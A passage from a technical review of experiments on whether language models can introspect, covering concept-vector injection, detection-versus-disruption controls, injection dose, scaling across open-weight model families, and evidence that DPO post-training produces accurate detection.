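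If an injection biased a model towards yes, questions that the model normally answers with a confident yes would keep that answer or get a stronger one, whereas disruption would weaken it. Reversing the detection question, to ask whether the trial was free of any injection, can't on its own separate detection from disruption, because a model that noticed the injection and a model that was merely confused would both become less likely to say yes. The reversed question has to be compared with a factual question to which the model is normally just as sure of a yes.

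The logit results from Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B don't fit the disruption account well. It predicts that a confident "no" to a factual question should weaken, but in these models the preference for "no" grew stronger. Godet's commenter also found that concept vectors had more effect than random vectors of the same length, so the effect doesn't depend only on the size of the disturbance.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* approaches the problem by asking which part of a concept vector leads to detection. Its authors injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and split them into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. Subtracting the average vector of the poorly detected group from that of the well-detected group gives a direction d, of length 1. Any concept vector v then divides into a part along d and a remainder:

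v = (v·d)d + remainder.

If concepts were detected only because their vectors point along a direction d that makes the model more likely to answer yes, then swapping the components along d between a well-detected and a poorly detected concept should swap their detection rates. Swapping the remainders should have no effect. The table gives the measured rates.

| Concepts | Original vector | Part along d exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
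|---|---|---|---|
| Well detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Poorly detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Either exchange closes roughly 40 to 50% of the gap between the groups, so the direction matters, but about as much of the signal is elsewhere in the vector.

In another test, the experimenters took pairs of concepts, A and B, and separately injected the difference A − B and its opposite, B − A. If yes answers depended linearly on a single direction, one injection would make a yes more likely and the other would make it less likely, so at most one could trigger detection. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, but in only 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of poorly detected ones.

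These results are strong evidence against a yes-bias carried by one direction in Gemma 3 27B. They are weaker evidence against disruption, because a confused model should respond the same way to a vector and its opposite. The difference between 23.3% and 3.2% is evidence against disruption, because it means the model is much more sensitive to some kinds of change than to others, though longer vectors for some concepts could explain part of the difference.

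*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tests whether a model says yes to get an opening to talk about the concept it is being pushed towards. One version of the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Another rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept. Detection stayed at moderate rates under both, with no false positives. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. This is only weak evidence that size makes detection more robust, because it comes from just two models from different developers.

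If the model's answers came from random confusion, they should carry no information about which concept was injected. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) measured this information in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by injecting one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation and testing whether the model could identify it. Perfect identification would yield log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits, and 1.05 bits when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in language models might work.

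If a model correctly names the injected concept, its report isn't pure noise. Lederman and Mahowald object that a correct name doesn't establish recognition, because an injection makes the concept's name more likely whether or not the model has noticed anything. Injecting "bread" can carry information about bread into the answer in the same way that a prompt about baking would.

### Noticing something without knowing what

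The objection leads to Lederman and Mahowald's main claim, that detection in large open models is "content-agnostic". They argue that the model detects that something unusual has happened but cannot tell from the detection which concept is involved.

In 4,733 trials, Qwen reported detecting a thought but then named a specific wrong concept, which was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. The helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4 also often produced "apple" when there was no injection. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept had been.

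The "apple" guesses have only a partial explanation. When the prompt is "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may be falling back on its standard example of a word. But Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% on the same prompt and still guesses it most often after an injection. Telling Qwen about injections isn't enough to make the word likely either, since without an actual injection the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer.

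Wrong guesses can't settle the question, because they come by definition from trials on which the model failed to identify the content. The grader, another language model, was also told to be "extremely lenient", so it may have accepted close guesses as correct and marked mostly unrelated ones wrong. Lederman and Mahowald therefore ran three more experiments to test whether detection and identification can occur separately.

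In one control experiment, they put the injected concept into the conversation as a visible word, so that the model appeared to have acknowledged the instructions with "Bread" instead of its usual "Ok". This improved both models' naming of the concept much more than their detection of the injection. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points in correct naming and 11.4 in detection. When the word appeared without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one.

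In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the user's question, before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen named the concept much less often when the injection was in the later half of the network. Correct naming thus depends partly on the injection staying active while the model writes. The timing of the answers also fits this. Qwen often reported a detection with its first token and gave wrong guesses after about 12 words, while correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35.

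These experiments are good evidence that detection and naming are separate processes in Qwen, and the priming result extends this evidence to Llama. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion for Gemma 3 27B by tracing the two processes to largely different parts of the network. The evidence that detection uses no content at all is weaker, because a detector could respond to content that never reaches the model's answer.

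Lederman and Mahowald still regard the detection as introspection. They compare it to an influential 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up explanations for their own behavior. On this comparison, the model does detect an anomaly, then generates a made-up description of its content.

Lindsey's summary score requires both detection and naming, which complicates comparisons between models. Naming may depend on how strongly the vector steers the model while it writes, so a newer model could score higher because its concept vectors steer it more cleanly, even if it is no better at detecting them. Separate detection rates, measured with the injection switched off before the answer, would be a better basis for ranking models.

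### An anomaly inside the model or in the prompt

A model that detects an injection may be noticing only that something is unusual, rather than anything specifically internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's design cannot separate these possibilities. The model's state is unusual on every injection trial and normal on every control trial, so "my activations were altered" and "something is odd here" are always true or false together.

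In an added control condition called "gaslight", the prompt tells the model, before describing the experiment, that it is obsessed with a certain concept and wants to relate everything to it. This pushes the model towards the concept through text alone, without anyone editing its activations. If the model's reports track internal tampering, it should not report an injected thought on these trials.

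Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false positives and a fair rate of detection. But they also labeled gaslight trials, in which the prompt plants an obsession, as injections. That error alone is understandable, because the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, and neither describes these trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third choice, manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices but failed with three.

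The failures are somewhat ambiguous, since a model with a strong preference for one of three labels would fail regardless of what it had sensed. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack introspection. They also note that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where a disturbance came from, as a person can feel uneasy without knowing why. Lederman and Mahowald's result with the visible word suggests a limit to the explanation, because not every oddity leads a model to claim an injection. An unprompted "Bread" in the conversation is odd, yet without an injection it never led their much larger models to claim one. However, an instruction to be obsessed with bread probably changes the model's activations far more than a stray word does.

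Model size does not explain which models pass the easier version of the test. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, while the newer Qwen3-32B, less than half its size, reproduced the effect. Singh and colleagues observe that if the two-choice test measured introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially better at introspection than the Claude models Lindsey tested. Few people would expect that of an older and weaker model, so the result is a good reason not to compare raw detection rates across laboratories.

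In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), the experimenters changed a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models registered the change, in that they assigned lower probabilities to the text after it, but almost none said that anyone had interfered. When a model did mention the anomaly, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The ability to notice the switch had no clear relation to a model's number of parameters. Models told about injected thoughts make the opposite error and report injections that never happened. In both cases, the models' explanations for an oddity seem to depend more on what the conversation makes plausible than on its actual source.

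### Predicting internal states from the input alone

Some studies ask a model to predict a measurement of its own activations instead of answering a yes-or-no question. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), Llama-3.1-8B read a series of sentences, each with one of two labels. The label recorded whether the model's internal state for that sentence fell above or below a cutoff along a chosen direction. The model then labeled new sentences more accurately than chance.

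Singh and colleagues tested whether a model needs any access to its internal state to predict the labels. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the sentence's words before the first layer processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. A sentence about cruelty and a sentence about kindness put the model in different states, but a reader could learn to predict the labels from the sentences alone.

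In a second control, they trained the classifier that defines the direction on shuffled labels, so the directions had no connection to the sentences' meaning. The labels from these directions still depended on the model's internal state, so a model with free access to that state could have learned them. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, so having nearly nine times as many parameters did not provide that access.

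A test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief had the same result. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements that conflicted with what they had learned, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured the strength of each competing belief in the model's layers and sorted it into one of three levels, and the model had to predict the level. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about the true belief and 42% about the false one. Classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 57% of the time about the true belief and 50% about the false one.

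If a classifier does as well as the model, the model may still have used something other than the same shortcut, but the test gives no reason to think so. Improvement with size on this kind of test would also be hard to interpret, because a more capable model is likely to be better at picking up patterns in text.

Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, since the prompt is identical with and without an injection. But Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector might not be introspecting in the sense that interests many philosophers. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of some internal vector exceeds a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but nothing in it would represent that state as its own. They suggest testing for this shortcut with cases where the vector is long but nothing was injected,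 and cases where an injection leaves the length unchanged. They are asking for what Lindsey calls metacognitive representation. A model can lack this and still meet the definition of introspection as accurate, causally grounded reporting.

### The models that outsiders cannot test

The widest check so far is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a review published on December 4, 2026, for Eleos AI, an organization that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Shiller reran existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection to see how much of the effect each could account for. The review also examined the relationship between accurate reports and a model's tendency to deny that it has mental states.

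Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-access, which generally weakens the case for introspection. This conclusion depends partly on Shiller's assumption that we should not expect current training methods to produce introspection by default. Under that assumption, a simpler explanation is preferable when it covers most of the evidence. Someone who thought training was likely to produce some self-monitoring would give more weight to the results that simpler explanations don't cover, such as the logit results in the largest open models.

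Shiller adds that the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine directly. Users of Claude can read its answers but cannot inject a vector, read its logits layer by layer or compare it with its base model. Failures in open models therefore don't show that Opus 4.1 also fails, but they do show that a model can produce its published pattern of results, with some correct detections and no false positives, and still fail stricter tests. Shiller thinks it is therefore up to researchers with special access to demonstrate that their models are different.

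Anthropic could meet much of that burden with existing experiments. It could publish the shift in logits on Lindsey's factual questions, ask Claude about injections into another model, and add the gaslight condition with a third answer. Running all three on successive Claude models would also show whether the simpler explanations become less plausible as capability grows, which the scattered results from open models can only suggest.

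## Tests across model sizes in open-weight families

Testing every size in an open-weight family comes closer to isolating the effect of scale than comparing generations of Claude does. Some published tests found that larger models are better at reporting injections, while others found no trend, and two projects got conflicting results from the same six models. Most of the conflict seems to come from differences in what the experimenters counted as success and how strong their injections were.

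### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. They used two tasks in which a general push towards "yes" doesn't help.

The first task, sentence localization, follows a design by Godet. The model reads several numbered sentences while the experimenters inject a concept vector into the tokens of one of them. The prompt tells the model that one sentence has an injected thought and ends with "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE", so the model only has to supply a number. The experimenters take the number with the highest logit as its answer. They keep the sentences fixed and move the injection through every position, so the text gives no clue and a model that always answers "1" scores at chance, which is 20% with five sentences and 10% with ten.

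In the other task, strength comparison, two sentences receive the same vector at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and the model has to pick the sentence with the stronger injection. The experimenters then run a second trial with the strengths swapped. A model that always picks the same position gets one of the two trials right, so chance is 50%.

The team used 1,000 concept vectors, half for concrete nouns and half for abstract contrasts such as cooperation versus competition. They tried every third layer and six strengths from 1 to 250. Llama's localization accuracy with five sentences was at most 20% for the 1B model, about 65% for the 3B and about 88% for the 8B, measured at each model's best layer and strength. Gemma 4 started higher and rose less. Its three sizes reached about 85%, 90% and 95% on strength comparison with abstract concepts. Hahami and colleagues conclude that introspective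 ability generally increases with scale, though not with every increase in model size.

Within both the Llama and Gemma families, the models tested differ in more than size. The 8B Llama belongs to an earlier release than the other two Llama models. The largest Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so it does roughly as much computation per token as the 4B model.

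### Peak accuracy and average accuracy

The rise looks much smaller when the scores are averaged over every layer and strength tested. Hahami and colleagues report these averages for the untrained Llama models, using ten sentences and strengths from 1 to 10 for localization.

| Model | Sentence localization | Strength comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 41.6% |
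| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

A model can have a high peak and a low average if it succeeds at only a few settings. The 8B model has 32 layers, so testing every third layer at four strengths gives 44 settings. If it scored 100% at three of them and 10% at the rest, its average would be about 16%, close to the measured figure. The peak shows whether the ability appears at any setting, and the average indicates how wide the range of suitable settings is. A monitoring system that relied on a model's reports would need a wide range, because nobody could choose the layer or strength of a naturally occurring state.

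In the strength comparison, all three models average below the 50% that guessing or a fixed preference for one position would give. Either they tended to pick the sentence with the weaker injection, or the scoring allowed answers other than the two sentence numbers. In both cases, the rise from 30.2% to 44.1% is a move towards chance, so it is poor evidence of growing skill.

The peaks also depend on the evaluation. Ten sentences should be harder than five, but in a ten-sentence evaluation that used 50 concepts instead of 1,000, the untrained 3B and 8B models both peaked at 100%, while the 1B model peaked at 15.4%. Both evaluations show a gap between 1B and 3B, but only the five-sentence one shows a gap between 3B and 8B. Fine-tuning on this task raised the 1B model's average to 60.6%, far above the untrained 8B model's, so its initial failure was not a fixed limit of its size.

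### Whether finding the sentence requires introspection

Since the text is the same wherever the injection falls, a model that finds the right sentence must be using its activations. Its answer meets the definition of introspection used here because it is accurate, depends causally on the injection and does not come from reading its own output. Llama-3.1-8B could locate injections even though its yes-or-no answers showed only a general bias, which suggests that yes-or-no questions can miss information a model has.

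A fairly simple mechanism could produce the same answers. When the model is about to write the number, it attends to all the sentences. If the injection makes one sentence's activations stand out, attention may give that sentence more weight and copy the number next to it. The model would not need to represent the oddity as a fact about its own processing. It also would not need to decide whether an injection had happened, because the prompt already gives that information. The strength-comparison task has the same weakness, since the more strongly altered sentence should stand out more.

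The "gaslight" control of Singh and colleagues, which plants an obsession through text alone, suggests a similar check here. An experimenter could word one sentence strangely, inject nothing, and ask the model which sentence has the injected thought. If larger models chose the strange sentence as readily as they choose an injected one, the comparison across sizes would be measuring sensitivity to anything unusual. As another baseline, the experimenter could ask each model which sentence mentions a particular object. If Llama 1B failed that too, its low score would reflect trouble following the task more than a lack of introspection.

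### Injection dose

The dose of an injection is how much it disturbs the network, which depends on the length of the added vector relative to the model's ordinary activations. A model can detect an injection only at intermediate doses, and this range differs between models.

The strengths reported in different studies are hard to compare because some studies rescale the concept vector before multiplying it and others don't. Lindsey multiplied the vector at its original length by 1 to 8, whereas Hahami and colleagues first rescaled each vector to length 1. If a concept vector has length 20, strength 4 on the original vector adds a vector of length 80, while strength 5 on the rescaled vector adds one of length 5, which is one sixteenth as long.

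*Same size, different mind*, a blog post about one of the two Qwen ladders, describes how a weak dose produced a convincing but false null result. The experimenter began with a dose chosen to steer the model while keeping its text coherent. At that dose, no model named an injected concept in any of its 216 trials, not even a code-tuned model in which other researchers had reported the effect. The control trials produced no false successes, and the grader correctly passed an example of an ideal report, so the rest of the setup appeared to work.

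The experimenter found the problem by measuring how far the injection moved the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.012 for the concept vector and 0.009 for a random vector, so the concept itself had barely any effect. The injection was roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's. The experimenter then fixed a new strength of twice the vector's original length before looking at any detection scores, which avoided tuning the experiment until it gave a positive result.

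Lederman and Mahowald found that different injection strengths worked for different models. In Llama 3.1 405B, strengths from 3 to 6 produced detection rates below 25% even at the best layer. Strengths from 7 to 10 worked better, but at 11 coherence almost completely collapsed. Qwen3-235B responded at strengths from 3.5 to 6. Testing both models at strength 5 would therefore have made the smaller one look much better at introspection, while testing both at 9 would probably have suggested the opposite.

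*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that in Gemma 3 27B, detection falls back at high injection strengths, while the model keeps getting better at naming the concept when made to give a name. A score based on naming alone would miss the decline in detection.

Using the same nominal strength at every model size mixes up the effects of size and dose. Scaling the strength by the original length of each model's vectors helps, but does not guarantee an equal disturbance. A better method is to set the dose separately for each model, for example at the largest strength at which it can still do simple arithmetic.

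### Two ladders built from the same six models

Alibaba released chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Two small independent projects tested all six. One ran 24,600 trials in total, with four concepts and several layers and strengths. The other, described in *Same size, different mind*, ran 216 injection trials per model, with six concepts at one layer and one dose. The table shows the larger project's results and the smaller project's results at the corrected dose.

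| Model | Net detection, 24,600-trial project | Refusals, 24,600-trial project | Claimed an injection, *Same size, different mind* | Named the concept, same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B chat | −34.8 points | 19.8% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 1.5B chat | −12.8 points | 19.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 3B chat | +28.4 points | 3.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 7B chat | +31.3 points | 3.1% | 30.6% | 0% |
| 14B chat | +41.1 points | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
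| 32B chat | −48.8 points | 43.9% | 47.2% | 0% |
| 32B code-tuned | +58.5 points | 0% | not given | 2.3% |

In the 24,600-trial project, performance rises from 3B to 14B and then collapses at 32B, largely because of a scoring error. The 32B chat model often replied that, as an AI, it did not experience thoughts, and the grader counted these refusals as failures on both injection and control trials. This is reasonable on an injection trial, because the model missed the injection. But a model that refuses on a control trial has not claimed an injection, so its reply should not count as a false positive. Refusals made up about 65% of the 32B model's control replies, which accounts for nearly all of its 64.6% failure rate on those trials.

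With refusals excluded, the 32B model has a success rate of 20.8%, a false positive rate of 0.8% and a net score of +20 points. Counting refusals as denials, which fits the definition of net detection better, lowers the net score to about +16. Both scores show some ability to tell the trials apart but are below the 3B model's score, so the corrected results don't extend the upward trend to 32B.

The same error affects the smaller model sizes. Excluding refusals changes the 1.5B model's score from −12.8 to +13.2 points, so introspection seems to appear suddenly at 3B partly because of the grading.

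The project nevertheless concluded that introspection scales up to 32B, because the code-tuned 32B model scored +58.5 points with no refusals. But that model differs from the 14B chat model in post-training as well as size. Alibaba released code-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in all six sizes. Comparing those would avoid most of the refusal problem, but neither project did so.

*Same size, different mind* reports very different results for the same chat models. No model of any size correctly named a concept. The 32B model claimed an injection on 47% of injection trials and never without one, which is a high net detection score by the usual definition. Detection varied irregularly with size, with the 14B model near the bottom and the 32B model at the top. The post doesn't report how often the models answered "yes" when random vectors were injected, so some of these detections could come from general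 disruption.

Several differences between the projects could explain the conflict:

- **Prompt and grading.** The larger project asked whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing, and accepted descriptions as well as names. One reply to a "silence" injection described quiet and an absence that "invites consideration". A vector for silence could color a description in this way without the model detecting anything. The smaller project required a coherent reply that named the concept.
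- **Concepts.** Averaged over the 3B, 7B and 14B models, the larger project's net detection was 66 points for "silence" but only 17 for "ocean". With so few concepts, replacing one could change the whole curve.
- **Dose.** The larger project tried several strengths. The code-tuned model did best at 3 and the 32B chat model at 4 to 5. If the two projects' scales match, the single strength of 2 in the smaller one was too low for both models, and further below the chat model's best.

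*Same size, different mind* mainly claims that post-training, not size, determines whether a model can name the concept. The dose matters for this claim, which rests on five successes in 216 trials for the code-tuned model and none for the chat model. If both models had the same true success rate, all five successes would come from the same model about 6% of the time. The post reports a 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.8% for the code-tuned model, but a standard calculation gives about 1% to 5%. The author presents the difference between the models as an observation on one pair and lists luck among the possible explanations.

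Changing the prompt alone can shift scores as much as any of these differences. *Latent Introspection* tested the code-tuned 32B model under 24 combinations of framing and background information, and its detection sensitivity ranged from 0.3% to 39.9%. So the smaller project's 2.3% and the larger one's 58.5 points may both be fair measurements of the same model under different conditions.

### A null result at 405 billion parameters

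Another independent experimenter tried to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models with conventional post-training. The test injected two concepts, love and writing in capital letters, at layer 84 of 126, using strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 and two versions of the prompt. There were 20 trials of each combination. None of the 400 injection trials met all four of Lindsey's criteria, and 80 control trials gave no false positives. Below a strength of about 11, the model wrote coherent text in which the concept did not appear, and above it, the model named the concept but the text made no sense. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 and at more finely spaced strengths also produced no successes.

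The experimenter tentatively concluded that strict introspection depends on something in Anthropic's post-training, probably combined with the scale of its largest models. The null result is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently large chat model will match Opus 4.1 under similar settings. If Llama had a 20% success rate at even one tested combination, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials there would have been only about 1%.

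Lederman and Mahowald, however, found both detection and correct naming in the same model. Their best results came at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the network, where Llama detected 31.7% of injections and named 12.9% correctly. Detection was only 4.3% at layer 70, and correct naming fell to 0.7% at layer 80. The null experiment had concentrated on those later layers because Claude performs best about two thirds of the way through.

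At a true rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. If only half the replies were coherent, that chance would rise to about 25%. The grading was also lenient, so the rate under Lindsey's criteria would be even lower. The two results therefore conflict much less than they first appear to.

The strengths may also have been unsuitable. If the two projects measured strength in the same way, only one of the five main values, 10, fell within the range of 7 to 10 that worked for Lederman and Mahowald. The finer tests near 11 partly make up for this. The experiment also tested only two concepts, which is very few given how widely detection rates varied between concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Finally, the experimenter ran a compressed version of the model, with parameters stored as 8-bit numbers to save memory. The rounding could have disturbed the effect, although there is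 no direct evidence that it did.

The null result shows that Llama 3.1 405B does not easily pass the strict test at the settings that suit Claude. It does not establish whether the remaining difference comes from Anthropic's post-training, the size of Opus or the choice of settings.

### Broader comparisons

*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 blog post, applied the same protocol to 14 models from five families, including a 235-billion-parameter Qwen. It used 50 concepts, seven relative depths and five strengths. It corrected for yes-bias by subtracting each model's shift towards yes on factual questions from its shift on the detection question.

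The average difference was close to zero (+0.013 logits), but individual models showed large effects in both directions. A 1.7B Qwen scored +4.14 and a 3B Llama +3.27, while a 32B Qwen scored −2.83. In these results, size does not predict the score, even among the Qwen models. The post also describes a test in which each model was asked whether it detected one concept while a different one was injected. No model answered yes significantly more often when the concepts matched.

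These results seriously challenge the idea that introspection simply improves with size, but the score has two weaknesses. It averages over all layers and injection strengths, which can hide an ability that appears at only a few settings, as it nearly does for Llama in the localization task. It may also penalize capable models. In the post's own analysis, injection pulled confident answers towards uncertainty, and it moved the most confident answers furthest. A larger model that is more certain the Earth isn't flat could therefore shift more on the factual question and score lower, even if it detected injections just as well.

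*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found no introspective ability in eight models between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. It altered internal activations in ways other than injecting concepts, such as rescaling them, and asked the models whether their computation had changed. In 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials on two 7B models, the models' reports ranked the altered trial higher 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier reading the activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, so the alteration was strong enough to detect.

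This study is a limited test of scale because it covers seven families instead of a ladder of sizes within one family, and two models at the ends of its size range often failed to give scorable answers. It is more useful as a warning about how much the method matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on essentially every trial here, but it scored +31 points in the 24,600-trial ladder and claimed an injection on 31% of trials in *Same size, different mind*.

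An experiment that set the injection strength separately for each model found a clearer benefit from size, but model family made a larger difference. It tested Qwen3 at 8B and 32B, Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B, and Gemma 4 at 31B. Each model saw worked examples and then judged whether a new injection was in an early, middle or late layer. Qwen3-32B reached perfect accuracy and beat Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B beat both Olmo models, including the 32B one. On a similar task about injection strength, only Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B generalized to strengths missing from the examples. Because the models were given worked examples, these tasks partly test in-context learning, which larger models are usually better at anyway.

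The benefit of scale is less clear among larger models. *Latent Introspection* repeated its main test on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both showed signs of introspection, but neither was clearly better than the study's original 32B model.

Control of internal states, a related ability, rises most consistently with size. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, followed their labeling task with one in which models had to shift their own activations towards one of the two labels. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the effect generally grew with size. It was much stronger when a model could write its own sentence, which lets it choose words that produce the required activations. Lindsey's experiment on control in Claude found no such advantage for more capable models.

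*Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey, found that studies generally report an association between size and metacognitive ability, a broader category than introspection that includes judging one's own confidence. It cautions that the evidence comes mainly from models below 9 billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size, tested on different tasks. Even for confidence, the direction can vary by family. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), scores fell with size in Qwen, rose in GPT-5.4 and stayed flat in Gemma. The largest open models tested so far with injected concepts, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, come from different families and need different doses. No one seems to have published injection tests on a single family ranging from a few billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, with the dose set separately for each model.

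## Which stage of training produces detection

The effect of training is easier to isolate than the effect of size, because copies of one model saved at successive stages all have the same number of parameters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues gave such copies the injected-thoughts test. In the one model family where they could follow every stage, accurate detection first appeared after DPO, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

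### From base model to finished model

The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about as often in control trials, which had none (42.3%), as in trials with injections at strengths up to 4 (39.5% to 41.7%). The post-trained version gave no false positives. At strength 4, its net detection was 38.2 points, compared with −2.7 for the base model.

This comparison covers all of Google's post-training at once. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint from each stage, so Macar and colleagues could test the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning. The base and SFT checkpoints often claimed injections that had not happened. At layer 25 and strength 4, net detection rose from −11.5 points after SFT to +9.8 after DPO, and the false positive rate fell to about zero. The share of injections that the model both detected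 and named rose only from 1.7% to 3.5%. Macar and colleagues describe DPO as the first stage with this pattern and report no further change from the final reinforcement learning stage.

A score of −11.5 means that the SFT checkpoint claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one, so injections clearly affected its answers, but in the wrong direction. Grading may explain part of this, because the grader counts incoherent replies as failures to detect. Injections make replies incoherent, so this rule lowers the score mainly on injection trials.

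### The contrast between two answers

SFT and DPO can use the same prompts and the same good answers. The difference is in what they reward. SFT raises the probability of each example answer. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, using the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [(log π(preferred) − log π_ref(preferred)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy made before DPO began. The first difference measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the differences.

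The two copies are identical at the start, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the loss falls to 0.47 with β at 0.1. If training had instead raised both log probabilities by 2, the loss would have stayed at 0.69. Learning what the two answers have in common, such as their language or topic, therefore doesn't lower the DPO loss, although it does lower the SFT loss.

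Macar and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint in several ways to find out which part of this procedure matters, using 5,000 random pairs from Olmo's preference data. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

| Training | Net detection (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0% |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8% |
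| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with preferred and rejected shuffled at random | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |
| The same SFT, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |
| DPO with preferred and rejected reversed | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0% |

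The successful runs all push the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one, and this is the only thing they share. Good answers alone can't explain the improvement, because SFT on those same answers left the model as inaccurate as before. The frozen reference model doesn't explain it either, since DPO worked nearly as well without it, and adding a penalty to keep SFT close to the original model didn't help. The exact form of the DPO loss seems unimportant, because another loss that compared the two answers did equally well.

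The shuffled run is the most informative control because it keeps the text and the loss and removes only the information about which answer is better. It ended near zero, about 12 points above the SFT checkpoint, which is nearly half the improvement from standard DPO. A model can move from −11.5 towards zero just by saying yes less often on every kind of trial, so some of the improvement may come from further training disturbing the model rather than from the preferences. Only the runs with correctly labeled pairs went clearly above zero.

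The subject of the pairs matters much less. Macar and colleagues divided the data into eight domains, including code, mathematics, science and safety. Net detection stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 points whichever domain they removed. When they trained on one domain at a time, it ranged from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual data. The safety figure has a margin of 2.7 points, so it is weak evidence that every domain is enough on its own. The low safety figure does count against the idea that detection comes from examples that teach a model how to talk about itself as an AI or when to refuse, since most of those examples should be in the safety data.

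### Fewer false alarms or greater sensitivity

In raw percentages, the whole improvement comes from fewer false alarms. At strength 4, Gemma's post-trained version claimed an injection on about 38% of injection trials, slightly less often than the base model, but it stopped making such claims on control trials. In Olmo, the detection rate probably fell. The DPO checkpoint detected about 10% of injections, and the SFT checkpoint must have claimed injections more often than that if its false positive rate was above roughly 21%.

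Post-training must have increased the sensitivity of Gemma's answers as well as making the model more cautious. The base model had a sensitivity (d′) of about zero, so raising its threshold until false positives fell to 1% would have cut its detection rate to about 1% too. The post-trained model had a detection rate of 38% with 1% false positives, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.

The case is less clear for Olmo. Under the standard formula, a higher threshold can't turn a negative net score into a positive one, but the formula assumes that the evidence varies equally on injection and control trials. An injection might instead change the evidence a lot on some trials and very little on others. If the SFT checkpoint had a 40% false positive rate and DPO cut it to 1% only by raising the threshold, the published net scores would require the evidence to vary about three times as much on injection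 trials as on control trials, which is a large but possible difference.

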